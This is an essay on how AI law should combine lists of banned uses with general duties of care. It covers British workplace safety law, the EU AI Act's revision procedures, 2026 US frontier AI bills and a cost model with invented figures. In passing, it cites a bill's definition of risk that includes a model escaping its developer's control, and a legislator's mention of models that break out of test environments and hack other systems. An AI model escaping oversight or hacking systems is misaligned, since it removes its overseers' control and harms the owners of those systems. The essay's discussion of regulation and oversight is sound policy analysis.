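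### Vagueness

Critics say a firm cannot obey a duty it cannot interpret. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that the 1974 Act never defines "reasonably practicable" and that there is little clear case law on it. *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, decided 25 years before the Act, yet the phrase now helps determine whether a firm has committed a crime.

Most firms do not have to interpret the phrase on their own. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), a firm that follows an approved code of practice has done enough on the matters the code covers. A firm that departs from the code must show it complied in some other way. Robens also proposed that inspectors usually begin with an improvement notice, which tells a firm what to put right. Codes and notices partly answer the fair-notice argument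 for lists, because a firm can learn what the duty requires before it faces punishment.

These replies are weaker for new technology. HSE says that benchmarks for AI at work are still developing, and it plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Until good practice exists, a firm can follow the method in the forklift example, but it cannot be sure that an inspector will agree with the result. A general duty is vaguest when a technology is new, but that is also when a list is most likely to omit the technology and so impose no obligation on the firms using it.

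### Firms judging their own conduct

The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, told the Robens committee that it opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care. It warned that "safety standards would suffer" if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022) recalls that another critic, the author Patrick Kinnersly, called it a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everybody pulled together.

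Supporters reply that a firm's judgement can be challenged in court, where Section 40 of the 1974 Act reverses the usual burden of proof. The accused firm must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. When an MP asked the government to change this in 1975, the minister Harold Walker refused. He reasoned that defendants would already have considered what was practicable, because the duty required them to (Hansard, 1975). A similar rule would help an AI regulator considerably. A developer with thousands of internal test results would have to use them to justify its decision, and the prosecutor would not have to find the one result that showed carelessness.

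The reversed burden of proof matters only if prosecution is a real possibility, and a legislature can enact a general duty without reversing the burden. In an ordinary American negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the firm was careless.

Supporters can also point to the fall in work-related deaths in Britain, from over 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to around a tenth of that now, according to HSM. The Act probably contributed to this fall, but Ashton notes that whole industries have disappeared since Robens reported, so the figures cannot show how much.

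### The cost to small firms

An uncertain duty may suit large companies, which can pay for lawyers and safety teams, while a start-up may abandon a harmless product because it cannot tell how much testing is enough. Nonnecke replies that reasonableness depends on circumstances, so courts are unlikely to expect as much of a small developer as of a large one. Woods and Perrin likewise want small, low-risk firms to face little burden. But a small AI firm is not necessarily low-risk. Ten people can run a companion app with a million teenage users, and a court that excused the firm because of its size would leave those users less protected.

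Nonnecke adds that safety law did not ruin the car or toy industries. But both industries have to meet detailed safety standards, so their success supports regulation in general more than it supports open duties. British legislators came to think that their general duty covered too many self-employed people. Since October 2015, section 3 has applied to self-employed people only if their work fits a description in regulations, which in effect makes the duty depend on a list for them.

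Large firms might also raise the standard for everyone else by adopting precautions that only they can afford. But when a few employers go beyond good practice, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce the higher standard against others until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

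## The case for combining lists and duties

When HSE recognises a new precaution as good practice, a general duty gains a specific requirement without a vote in Parliament. Three proposals for AI law aim to combine lists and duties deliberately. The first starts with broad principles and makes them more specific as safety practices mature. The second adds a short list of bans to a general duty. The third gives officials access to each firm so they can agree with it on what its duty requires. A single law could do all three, and the bills now before the US Congress combine some of them.

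### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and three co-authors want frontier AI law to start mostly with high-level principles, with regulators and outside experts closely overseeing how developers apply them. The state would urgently build its own expertise, and the law would probably become more specific over time.

The paper offers criteria for deciding how specific each requirement should be. If people understand a risk poorly, a detailed rule may miss it or burden firms needlessly. If nobody knows which precautions work, a detailed rule may require the wrong ones. Firms that need certainty before they invest are usually better off with rules, though a long list of technical rules can be harder to follow than a clear principle. If firms profit from risks that other people bear, they will tend to interpret a principle in their own favor, so the state needs either a specific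 rule or a lot of oversight.

Schuett and colleagues would assign the writing of detailed rules to whichever body has the expertise and information, can update the rules easily, and has interests close to the public's. Legislatures are usually the slowest to revise rules. Private standards bodies may know more, but they can also be slow when they need consensus, and industry may dominate them. A regulator that delegates to such a body should be able to oversee its work and take back the task. The regulator can also keep the power to decide whether following a private standard counts as obeying the law.

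The paper applies these criteria to nine safety practices that the British government set out in 2023, and the answers differ a good deal:

- **Capability scaling policies** say which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger which extra safeguards, and when the developer would pause. The law should require such a policy and describe its main parts, but leave the details to firms for now, because experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate.
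- **Tests for dangerous capabilities** should also stay loosely defined, because the science is young and a fixed protocol could soon be obsolete.
- **Reporting to government** can be quite specific already. Officials know roughly what information they want, and firms have commercial reasons to withhold it.
- **Security against theft** falls in between. National security agencies know how hostile states steal secrets, but people understand attacks on AI systems themselves less well.

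The paper assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which by its own criteria is a reason for specific rules. It still prefers principles because it also assumes that regulators know too little to write good rules and are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. Its approach therefore depends on close oversight, without which developers would be left to supervise themselves.

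*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI wants mandatory standards, wants the government to have the final say, and calls principles necessary but insufficient. Its evidence is a good reason to let someone overrule the developers, but it is weaker evidence that an agency could write detailed rules well. A binding principle with real penalties would also meet part of ARI's complaint.

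### Bans on top of a general duty

A layered law forbids a few uses outright and puts all other uses under a duty of care. The bans cover uses that people reject no matter how carefully a firm carries them out.

The EU's ban on emotion inference does not cover software that predicts from calendars and email traffic who is about to resign. Under a layered law, which would combine such bans with a general duty, the software's maker would still have to consider foreseeable harm, such as managers denying promotion to the people it flags, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. If voters decided that no employer should have such a tool, however accurate, legislators could add it to the bans. The EU AI Act would probably impose similar open-ended duties on the maker once Article 9 applies, because Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. But the Act has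 no such duty for uses outside its categories. British workplace law comes closer to full layering, with specific regulations on top of a general duty, and so does the "loyalty two-step" that Hartzog and colleagues propose for privacy.

Businesses that support lists because they leave everything else unregulated would lose most of what they wanted under this compromise. A start-up with an unlisted product would again have to work out how much care is enough. Legislators could soften this by keeping the heaviest penalties for the named bans and starting with an improvement notice when a firm breaches the general duty. Firms would then have fair warning of any conduct that could ruin them, but they would have less to fear from neglecting the duty, at least until they received a notice.

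Senate negotiators have considered something similar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Officials with a blocking power decide when they see a particular model, whereas legislators who ban a use decide before anyone has built the product.

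### Supervision

Banks are a familiar example of supervised firms. Examiners can look through a bank's loans and press it to hold more capital before it has broken any specific rule. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes supervision as giving regulatory staff the power to gather information and significant discretion over how to use it.

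Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model can find unknown flaws in banking software. A rule might require the developer to run a specified test and report the result. A supervisor could read the results, find out how hard the testers had tried, have them repeat the work with better tools, and press for a limited release to banks' security teams before anyone else gets the model. If a second developer protected its model poorly against theft, the same supervisor might insist on better security before discussing release. Each developer would learn what its duty required before any harm occurred, which could cut enforcement lag considerably.

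Rival firms and the public would learn much less, because such conditions often stay confidential. Officials who spend years alongside a company may also come to share its view of what is reasonable. The GovAI article accepts that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with limited accountability. It recommends supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meet this test. The argument suits a handful of very large companies but would be hard to extend to the thousands of firms that might sell recruitment software. For most of those firms, a list or an ordinary duty would probably be enough.

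### The federal bills of late 2026

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three share the same basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, the government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would remain in force. The bills differ in how much they decide in advance.

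| Bill | Settled in the bill | Left open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised) | Advanced models face an evaluation regime | How safe a model has to be, as the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations test; the government can block a model |
| **MONITOR Act** | No advanced model may go on release without approval | Whether a particular model is safe enough | Independent verification organisations test; the government approves |
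| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Models face tests before internal or external use and must meet government standards | What the standards contain, and any limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the principles-first approach. Its July version was a bipartisan bill whose duties varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those duties included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, coverage depends on substantial spending on AI research and development. This gives firms clear notice because they know their own budgets in advance, though spending is a crude sign of danger.

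That version also used a list to limit an open duty. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defined which foreseeable risks counted, including conduct such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. It excluded risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. The think tank FAI, which supported the bill, notes that the bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan's revision, of which Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, would leave stronger state laws alone.

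Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). In September, he had backed "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The bill's central requirement, approval before release, is a rule because a developer either has approval or does not, but deciding whether to approve each model requires judgement. The requirement would remove enforcement lag for the public launch of a covered model. However, the developer may already have used the model internally for months by then, and the SAFE AI Act draft would have evaluators test it before internal use.

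The SAFE draft is closest to supervision, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Sanders and Casar would write a ban on that capability into the statute. Under the SAFE draft, officials could impose, adjust or lift a ban as they learned more. The limit could then follow the technology more closely, but voters would have less control over it.

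According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three relies on a list of banned uses. Each defines which developers or models the law covers and leaves most of the hard judgements to evaluators and officials, much as the EU's high-risk tier leaves them to firms.

### Whether principles harden without a crisis

The principles-first plan fails if rules never follow the principles. Its best historical example, American nuclear regulation, went from rules to principles. Regulators began with detailed requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. They shifted towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and operators found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues add that nuclear regulators started out knowing more than industry because the military had developed the technology, an advantage AI regulators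 don't have.

The short history of AI law is a little more encouraging. A few developers voluntarily wrote capability scaling policies in 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. California's 2025 frontier law made the voluntary practice a legal requirement there, without disastrous results. But developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain. A 2026 survey by ARI found no law or proposal that required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

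The push for government-set standards came after things had gone wrong. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Representative Don Beyer cites recent incidents as a reason for urgency. So duties to write and publish documents seem to become binding fairly easily, while limits on what a company may build or release seem to do so only after an alarming incident. This is a guess from very few cases.

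Legislators could plan the steps in advance. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops in 2023, suggest that developers first report whatever tests they run, and that regulators gradually turn those tests into requirements. A statute could set dates for this, but dates alone may not be enough. In the EU, technical standards came late, and legislators postponed the high-risk duties that depended on them.

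### Whether a list shrinks the duty beneath it

When a law combines a list of prohibited uses with a general duty, the duty may have little practical effect after some years. Courts sometimes infer that a legislature that named certain acts meant to leave others unregulated. Compliance staff have a limited budget and will usually first fund the items an auditor can tick off. Regulators are also tempted to focus on the list, because a breach of a ban is often easier to prove than a failure of care.

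Schuett and colleagues warn that rules encourage box-ticking and cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The scandal shows how a firm can pass a specific test while defeating its purpose. A general duty alongside the test might have given prosecutors another way to prosecute the same conduct.

Careful drafting can partly prevent a list from narrowing the general duty. Section 2 of Britain's 1974 Act lists specific precautions without limiting the general duty. ARI likewise argues that complying with a federal AI regime should not create immunity or a presumption against liability under other laws. Legislators often do the opposite. In Britain, following an approved code is enough to comply on the matters it covers, and in the EU a firm that meets an official technical standard is presumed to have met the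 law. These arrangements give firms certainty by narrowing the duty. That is reasonable for well-understood precautions such as machine guards, but a poor choice for AI safety tests that may be obsolete within a year.

### What the state would need to know

Supervision depends most heavily on expertise. To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its abilities with better prompts, extra tools or further training, a process called *elicitation*. A model that fails a hacking task when simply asked to do it may succeed with the right software around it. Developers know which techniques work on their own models and can hire the best technical staff. A government supervisor who reads that a model failed a test must judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

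Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rely on private experts. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says that freezing "the perfect rules" in place will not work. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. This accountability is essential because verifiers could otherwise compete for developers' business by being lenient. ARI objects that no such market exists yet. It wants the government to supply the checks at first, gradually hand them over to approved private firms, and always keep the power to step in. Demand for verifiers may grow quickly, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

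The state also has some expertise to build on. Toner and Fist point to its work in cybersecurity and nuclear technology, and suggest that even a modest registry of frontier models could be a "seed crystal" for a more capable regulator. Detailed rules would not get around a lack of expertise, because writing them takes at least as much knowledge as enforcing general duties. Bans that an inspector can apply without understanding the model would, but they do little about dangers that only a skilled tester can find.

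Building capacity takes time, and most of the SAFE draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. For more than a year, then, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but might have to rely on its developer to learn that it was dangerous.

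## When a list costs less than a general duty

Writing a detailed rule and enforcing a general duty may take similar expertise, but people pay for it at different times. A regulator that writes a rule does the research once, before anyone acts. Under a general duty, firms, lawyers and judges repeat much of that research whenever the question comes up. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its economic analysis of law on this difference, finding that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

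The choice therefore depends partly on how often a question arises. Suppose a regulator wants to set the largest acceptable gap between men's and women's rejection rates in recruitment software. The research would cost $2 million. Without a rule, each firm would spend $20,000 on lawyers and statisticians to reach its own answer. The rule saves money once more than 100 firms face the question, and with 1,000 firms it saves about $18 million. If only five firms sold such software, the rule would cost twenty times as much as leaving it to them. The cases also have to be alike. If the acceptable gap differed between nursing and lorry driving, the regulator would have to study each trade separately.

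Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do. A rule can therefore prevent some harm that a standard would only penalise afterwards, even if a court applying the standard would draw the line in the same place.

Whether to settle a law's content in advance is a separate question from how detailed to make it. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), an encyclopedia entry, covers the two questions in separate parts. A list of banned AI uses can be short and crude or long and intricate, so finding Annex III too complicated is not in itself a reason to prefer a general duty.

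### Fast change

A rule has to stay useful long enough to justify the research behind it. Ehrlich and Posner raised this problem well before Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). According to Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* (2004), Ehrlich and Posner argued that unforeseen changes make detailed rules obsolete sooner than general standards, so legislators have to revise the rules more often.

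AI is widespread, which favors rules, but it also changes quickly, which favors broad standards. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Kaplow to argue that the clarity of rules becomes a liability when technology changes quickly, because rules are expensive to make and therefore slow to adapt. It concludes that judge-made law and broadly worded statutes often cope better. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) uses the same theory to defend a rule-based approach, since AI is becoming part of ordinary life and courts would have to apply a standard over and over. But it warns against requiring specific technologies, because those requirements would go out of date.

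Fon and Parisi include both effects in one mathematical model, in which a legislator chooses how specific to make a law. Frequent use favors specific laws, and rapid change favors general ones. When both increase, the best choice depends on which effect is larger. Complexity has no clear effect because it makes both drafting and judging more expensive. But if a law is hard to amend, the legislator should word it more generally. By that reasoning, the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which only new legislation can change, should be less specific than the entries in Annex III, which the European Commission can add to by delegated act.

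Fon and Parisi's evidence is a count of provisions in European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only five on torts, the civil wrongs that include negligence. The German code of 1900 had 30 on torts, and a 2004 draft of a European code had 62. Fon and Parisi suggest that the industrial revolution was changing accidents too quickly for detailed rules to last, and that drafters could write more detailed rules once the pace slowed. This is plausible, but they call the evidence anecdotal. They also use a different factor, Germany's need to unify diverse legal regimes, to explain why the German code had fewer provisions on contracts than the French one. With several factors to choose from, they could probably have explained the opposite pattern too.

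### How precise a rule should be

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) distinguishes three qualities to consider when wording a rule. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a well-understood meaning, *accessible* if people can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the results its drafters wanted. Diver's example is the American rule that grounded commercial pilots at 60. Everyone understands it, but it grounds many pilots who could still fly safely. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the aim, though people would interpret it in widely different ways. Tables that combined age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure might identify dangerous pilots accurately, but would take a lot of work to use.

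A law on companion apps could forbid more than one unprompted message a day to a minor, forbid designs that create an unreasonable risk of dependence, or set out tables of permitted messages by age, time of day and hours of use. Legislators might try to clarify the "unreasonable risk" test by naming factors for courts to consider, but Diver thinks this adds little clarity unless the law also specifies how much each factor counts.

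Diver would choose between versions of a rule by comparing how many people comply, how often the rule covers the wrong cases, and how much it costs to write and apply. The best degree of precision varies from rule to rule. A transparent rule is more suitable when an agency has many cases to decide. Of four federal agencies that Diver studied, the mine safety agency had the most cases and the most transparent standard for setting penalties. A flexible or intricate rule is better when mistakes have very serious consequences.

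Diver also expects criteria for licences to be vaguer than bans, because officials who grant a licence have to predict how something complex will turn out. The MONITOR Act's open-ended test for approving a model follows this pattern.

Officials can correct a rule that fits badly, but amending it costs money, and the public bears losses in the meantime.

### A model of delay

A simple model with made-up figures can illustrate those losses. Suppose λ new harmful uses of AI appear each year, and each does harm worth *h* dollars a year until the law stops it. Officials revise a list of bans every *T* years, at a cost of *R* each time, and a revision takes *L* years to bind. A use that appears at a random moment waits *T*/2 years on average for the next revision, and then another *L* years. The yearly cost of the list is therefore:

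R/T + λh(L + T/2)

Revising more often shortens the wait but costs more. Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives −R/T² + λh/2 = 0, so the cheapest interval is:

T = √(2R / (λh))

At that interval, officials spend exactly as much on revisions as the public loses while waiting for them. Managers use a formula with the same structure to decide how often to reorder stock.

Under a general duty, a share *q* of firms stop the harm without any prompting. The rest continue for *D* years, until a regulator or court enforces the duty against them. Each of the *n* firms under the duty also loses *k* dollars a year to uncertainty, through legal advice and harmless products that it delays or abandons. The yearly cost of the duty is:

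λh(1 − q)D + nk

Schuett and colleagues note that open principles can lead firms to do too much or too little, depending on their attitude to risk. In this model, cautious firms raise *k* and bold ones lower *q*.

In this hypothetical example, each harmful use costs the public $10 million a year, and each revision of the list costs $5 million. A revision takes one year to become binding, half of firms comply without being prompted, and enforcement takes two years. The table shows the yearly costs for two rates of change.

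| | 4 new harmful uses a year | 16 new harmful uses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest interval between revisions | 6 months | 3 months |
| Cost of revisions | $10m | $20m |
| Harm while waiting for a revision | $10m | $20m |
| Harm before the revision binds | $40m | $160m |
| **Total for the list** | **$60m** | **$200m** |
| **Total for the duty** | **$40m + nk** | **$160m + nk** |

With four new uses a year, a general duty costs less than a list if uncertainty costs firms less than $20 million in total. If the duty covers 1,000 firms, that is $20,000 per firm, which a firm could easily spend on legal advice. With 16 new uses a year, the threshold rises to $40,000 per firm.

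When new uses appear faster, the share of the list's cost caused by the time revisions take to become binding rises from two-thirds to four-fifths. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that officials revisit AI thresholds regularly, for example every quarter or half-year, which are the cheapest intervals in the table. But with 16 new uses a year, moving from half-yearly to quarterly revision saves only $10 million. Even free, daily revisions would leave $160 million of harm. Halving the time a revision takes to become binding would save $80 million, reducing the list's cost to $120 million, which is less than the duty's.

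A long delay in revising the list is expensive even when new uses appear slowly. If revisions became binding only after five years, about as long as a typical British factory regulation took to become law before the Robens Report, the list would cost $220 million a year with only four new uses.

### When the duty loses its advantage

The duty's apparent advantage depends on fairly prompt enforcement and a fair number of firms complying unprompted. With four new uses a year, the duty costs $80 million if enforcement takes four years instead of two, and $64 million if only a fifth of firms comply unprompted. The list costs $60 million, so it is cheaper in both cases, even if uncertainty costs firms nothing.

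When new uses appear faster, the duty must also be enforced sooner to stay cheaper than the list. If uncertainty costs nothing, the duty is cheaper as long as enforcement takes less than three years with four new uses a year, or less than two and a half years with 16. The limit falls because each revision of the list can cover several uses at once, which lowers the list's cost per new use from $15 million to $12.5 million. The duty's cost per use, excluding uncertainty, stays at $10 million.

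So fast change does not by itself favor a general duty, although *Law Proofing the Future* might suggest that it does. If new uses appeared extremely quickly, the costs of revision and uncertainty would be small compared with the harm, and the law with the shorter delay would cost less. That delay is *L* for the list and (1 − q)D for the duty, and in the example both are one year. Real lists vary widely in how long they take to bind, and enforcement times also vary widely, so we cannot tell from the example which law would cost less in practice.

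Combining a list with a general duty can cost less than either alone. Suppose the duty applies to a new use until officials add it to the list. Half of firms stop at once, and the rest stop when the use is listed, which is sooner than the two years enforcement would have taken. With four new uses, the cheapest schedule is to revise the list about every eight and a half months. The combination then costs about $34 million plus uncertainty, compared with $40 million plus uncertainty for the duty alone. With 16 new uses, it costs about $108 million instead of $160 million. But if firms came to treat the list as their whole obligation, fewer would comply with the duty unprompted. If only a fifth did, the combination would cost about $50 million plus uncertainty with four new uses, and legislators would do better to drop the list.

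### What the model leaves out

The model counts the harm from uses missing from a list but not the loss when officials ban a harmless one, so it understates the losses from lists. It also makes a short delay look easier to achieve than it is, because officials who halve the time for study and consultation will probably make more mistakes. A general duty causes a similar loss when cautious firms abandon harmless products, but the model includes that loss in *k*.

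Frequent revision is also harder on firms than assumed in the model. Shavell (2008) argues that past compliance can reduce the benefit of changing a rule, which is a reason to keep rules fairly stable. A developer that has just rebuilt its app to satisfy January's list may have to rebuild it in April for a small gain in safety. With four new uses a year, if rebuilding cost firms $5 million per revision, the list's total cost would rise from $60 million to about $68 million.

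Avoidance could matter much more, because each harmful substitute for a banned feature would count as a new use in the model. If half of all bans, including bans on substitutes, led to another substitute, four new uses a year would become eight. The list would then cost about $108 million. The duty's cost would not change if the duty also covered the substitutes and regulators enforced it against them just as quickly.

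The model assumes that every firm obeys a ban once it takes effect, which favors the list. But it also favors the duty by leaving out what regulators and courts spend on cases, which Schuett and colleagues observe is often less under rules. If proving a lack of care cost $1 million more per case than proving a breach of a ban, four new uses a year with five cases each would add $20 million a year to the cost of the duty, canceling its whole advantage in the table.

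Political pressure could change almost any of the figures. A scandal might persuade legislators to ban a use within weeks, whether or not the use does much harm. Companies might delay a ban for years or get its wording narrowed until it covers little. Diver expects legislatures to prefer open wording anyway, because agreeing on details becomes harder as more people with different values take part. Open wording moves the disagreement to the regulator, where companies can also lobby for weak guidance or a smaller enforcement budget. A smaller budget would lengthen *D* and, once firms noticed that cases had become rare, probably lower *q*.

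## How long official lists take to revise

The model used the same delay for every list revision. Under the EU AI Act, adding a use within Annex III's eight areas could take months, while adding a ninth area or changing the bans in Article 5 requires legislation.

### The EU procedure

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether Article 5 or Annex III needs amending. The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

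Suppose a review finds that landlords increasingly let AI choose their tenants, and the Commission wants to add that use to Annex III. *Article 7*, published online by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets two conditions. The Commission must show that the software's makers intend it for one of the annex's eight areas, most likely essential services, and that it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already listed. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for this comparison, including how many people the software could harm, whether a rejected tenant could avoid it, how easily someone could reverse a wrong decision, and whether other EU laws already deal with the risk. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection does not fall.

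The Commission then adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the current rules give them three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both say before the deadline that they will not object. The European Commission's *Article 97* states that the Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

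On paper, revision is fairly quick. Reviews are yearly, so the next one comes an average of six months after a new harmful use appears. The longest objection period brings the total to about a year, plus the time the Commission needs to study the use and draft the act.

But Article 7 does not apply to Annex III until 2 December 2027, because the 2026 amendments postponed the whole section of the Act that contains it. Read literally, the Act does not let the Commission add a use before then. Even if the Commission found a legal way to add one earlier, that use would carry no high-risk duties until that date. The Commission can already use the same procedure to change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, because that chapter has applied since August 2025.

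The timetable for new areas is much slower. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider them by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, so an area it overlooks in 2028 might wait until 2032. Legislators would then still have to pass a law to add it.

These dates are deadlines, though, and the Commission can propose an amendment earlier. Parliament and the Council can also add a provision to a bill they are already negotiating. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) records that in January 57 members of Parliament asked for a ban on AI-made intimate images, and the ban took effect less than eleven months later.

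### The first yearly review

The Commission's first review was due in August 2025. In March 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had missed the deadline and planned to finish in April. The review came out on 20 May, more than nine months late.

The European Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025 and closed its public consultation on 18 July, so gathering evidence does not explain the delay. It studied incidents only up to the end of May 2025. The latest incident in the review was almost a year old at publication, and the review could not cover anything that AI products had started doing since.

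The consultation drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations. Companies sent 150, more than any other group, and civil society organisations sent 56. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% suggested changes to Annex III. The Commission says a significant number of the others considered the lists sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. Because the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, many respondents may have had nothing to say about the lists, so the figures don't measure how many approved of them.

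For evidence of harm, the Commission used a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database collects reports of AI incidents, mainly from the news, and it held 3,791 for the period from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission sorted them as follows:

- Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. Many were copyright disputes, privacy violations or military uses.
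- About 10% involved products that Annex I covers, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- Some were deepfakes without labels, which the Act's transparency duties address, and some were risks that had not yet harmed anyone.
- About 30%, or roughly 1,100 incidents, needed closer study. Two-thirds of these raised questions about the bans and one-third about the areas in Annex III.

Many of the incidents in the Annex III areas matched a listed use, such as software that scans job applications or flags people on housing benefit for fraud checks. The Commission judged others, including cameras that catch traffic offences, to be less risky than the uses on the list. But a "considerable number" fell within a listed area without clearly matching any use in it. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns, largely using deepfake videos and images. Annex III covers AI meant to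 influence elections or how people vote, but it is less clear whether it covers a faked video that discredits a minister two years before an election.

The Commission gives no exact figure for the incidents that the list missed, because the database's summaries were often too short to classify reliably. Its proportions put the number for Annex III below about 380, or a tenth of all incidents. Even an exact figure would measure harm poorly, since one incident might be a single fake video and another a benefits system that wrongly investigated thousands of people.

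Journalists also tend to cover harms that people can see. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software may never learn that software was involved, in which case no journalist will write about it. A review that relies on news reports will tend to find little evidence against the uses that victims know least about.

### What the Commission left for later

The Commission wanted to pursue one potential gap, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. It marked other concerns for monitoring. Three of these show how differently the procedure treats uses that may be equally harmful.

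One member state asked whether chatbots that offer mental health support should count as high-risk, and many respondents to the consultation raised the same concern about AI companions. The Commission replied that a chatbot sold to treat a condition falls under medical device law, and that the most harmful chatbots may already breach the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. Companion and therapy chatbots must all disclose that they are AI, and those that recognise emotions are high-risk. But the Commission accepted that most self-help chatbots match no use listed in Annex III, and decided to watch them closely "in the coming years".

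None of the eight areas obviously includes friendship or emotional support, so the Commission probably could not add companion apps by delegated act even with strong evidence of harm. Adding them would require a new area and therefore a new law. Until then, a developer whose app messages lonely teenagers every day usually does not have to assess the risks under Article 9.

Respondents complained that Annex III does not clearly cover software that landlords use to choose tenants, or software that phone and energy companies use to decide whom to serve. They also pointed out that the annex covers life and health insurance but not motor or home insurance. The Commission left many of these questions to its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which were still unfinished, and told its AI Office to monitor the area. If the guidelines do not settle the matter, a delegated act probably could,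 because housing and utilities are arguably essential services.

Energy, telecoms and financial firms increasingly use AI to collect debts. The Commission thought this use might belong under essential services or the administration of justice. Before deciding, it wants to know how widely firms use such systems and whether the systems harm vulnerable customers.

The Commission responded the same way to other suggestions. One member state wanted Annex III to cover systems that help officials decide who may own a gun, drive or handle explosives, but the Commission found "scant evidence" that these were high-risk. Another suggestion was to ban AI intended for making malware, but the Commission thought existing cybersecurity laws seemed to cover this. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, which is currently lawful but classed as high-risk. The Commission saw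 no evidence that high-risk status gave too little protection, though the duties attached to it had not yet begun to apply.

Article 7 does not require proof that a system has already hurt people. Its criteria let the Commission consider how severe the harm could be, how widely people are likely to use the system, and whether documented allegations have raised significant concerns. The review itself says the Commission has some discretion in applying these criteria. A system that wrongly approves gun licences could get people killed, whether or not it has yet. The Commission might answer that few authorities use such systems. That is a reasonable ground for waiting, but it is different from a lack of incidents.

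The Commission also had a better argument for waiting, which is that other laws in Europe still regulate unlisted uses. On addictive design, for example, it pointed to consumer law on unfair commercial practices and to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. In effect, the Commission was relying on the general duties in these laws to cover gaps in its list, so the gaps do less damage if authorities enforce those duties against AI products.

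### Why member states wanted to wait

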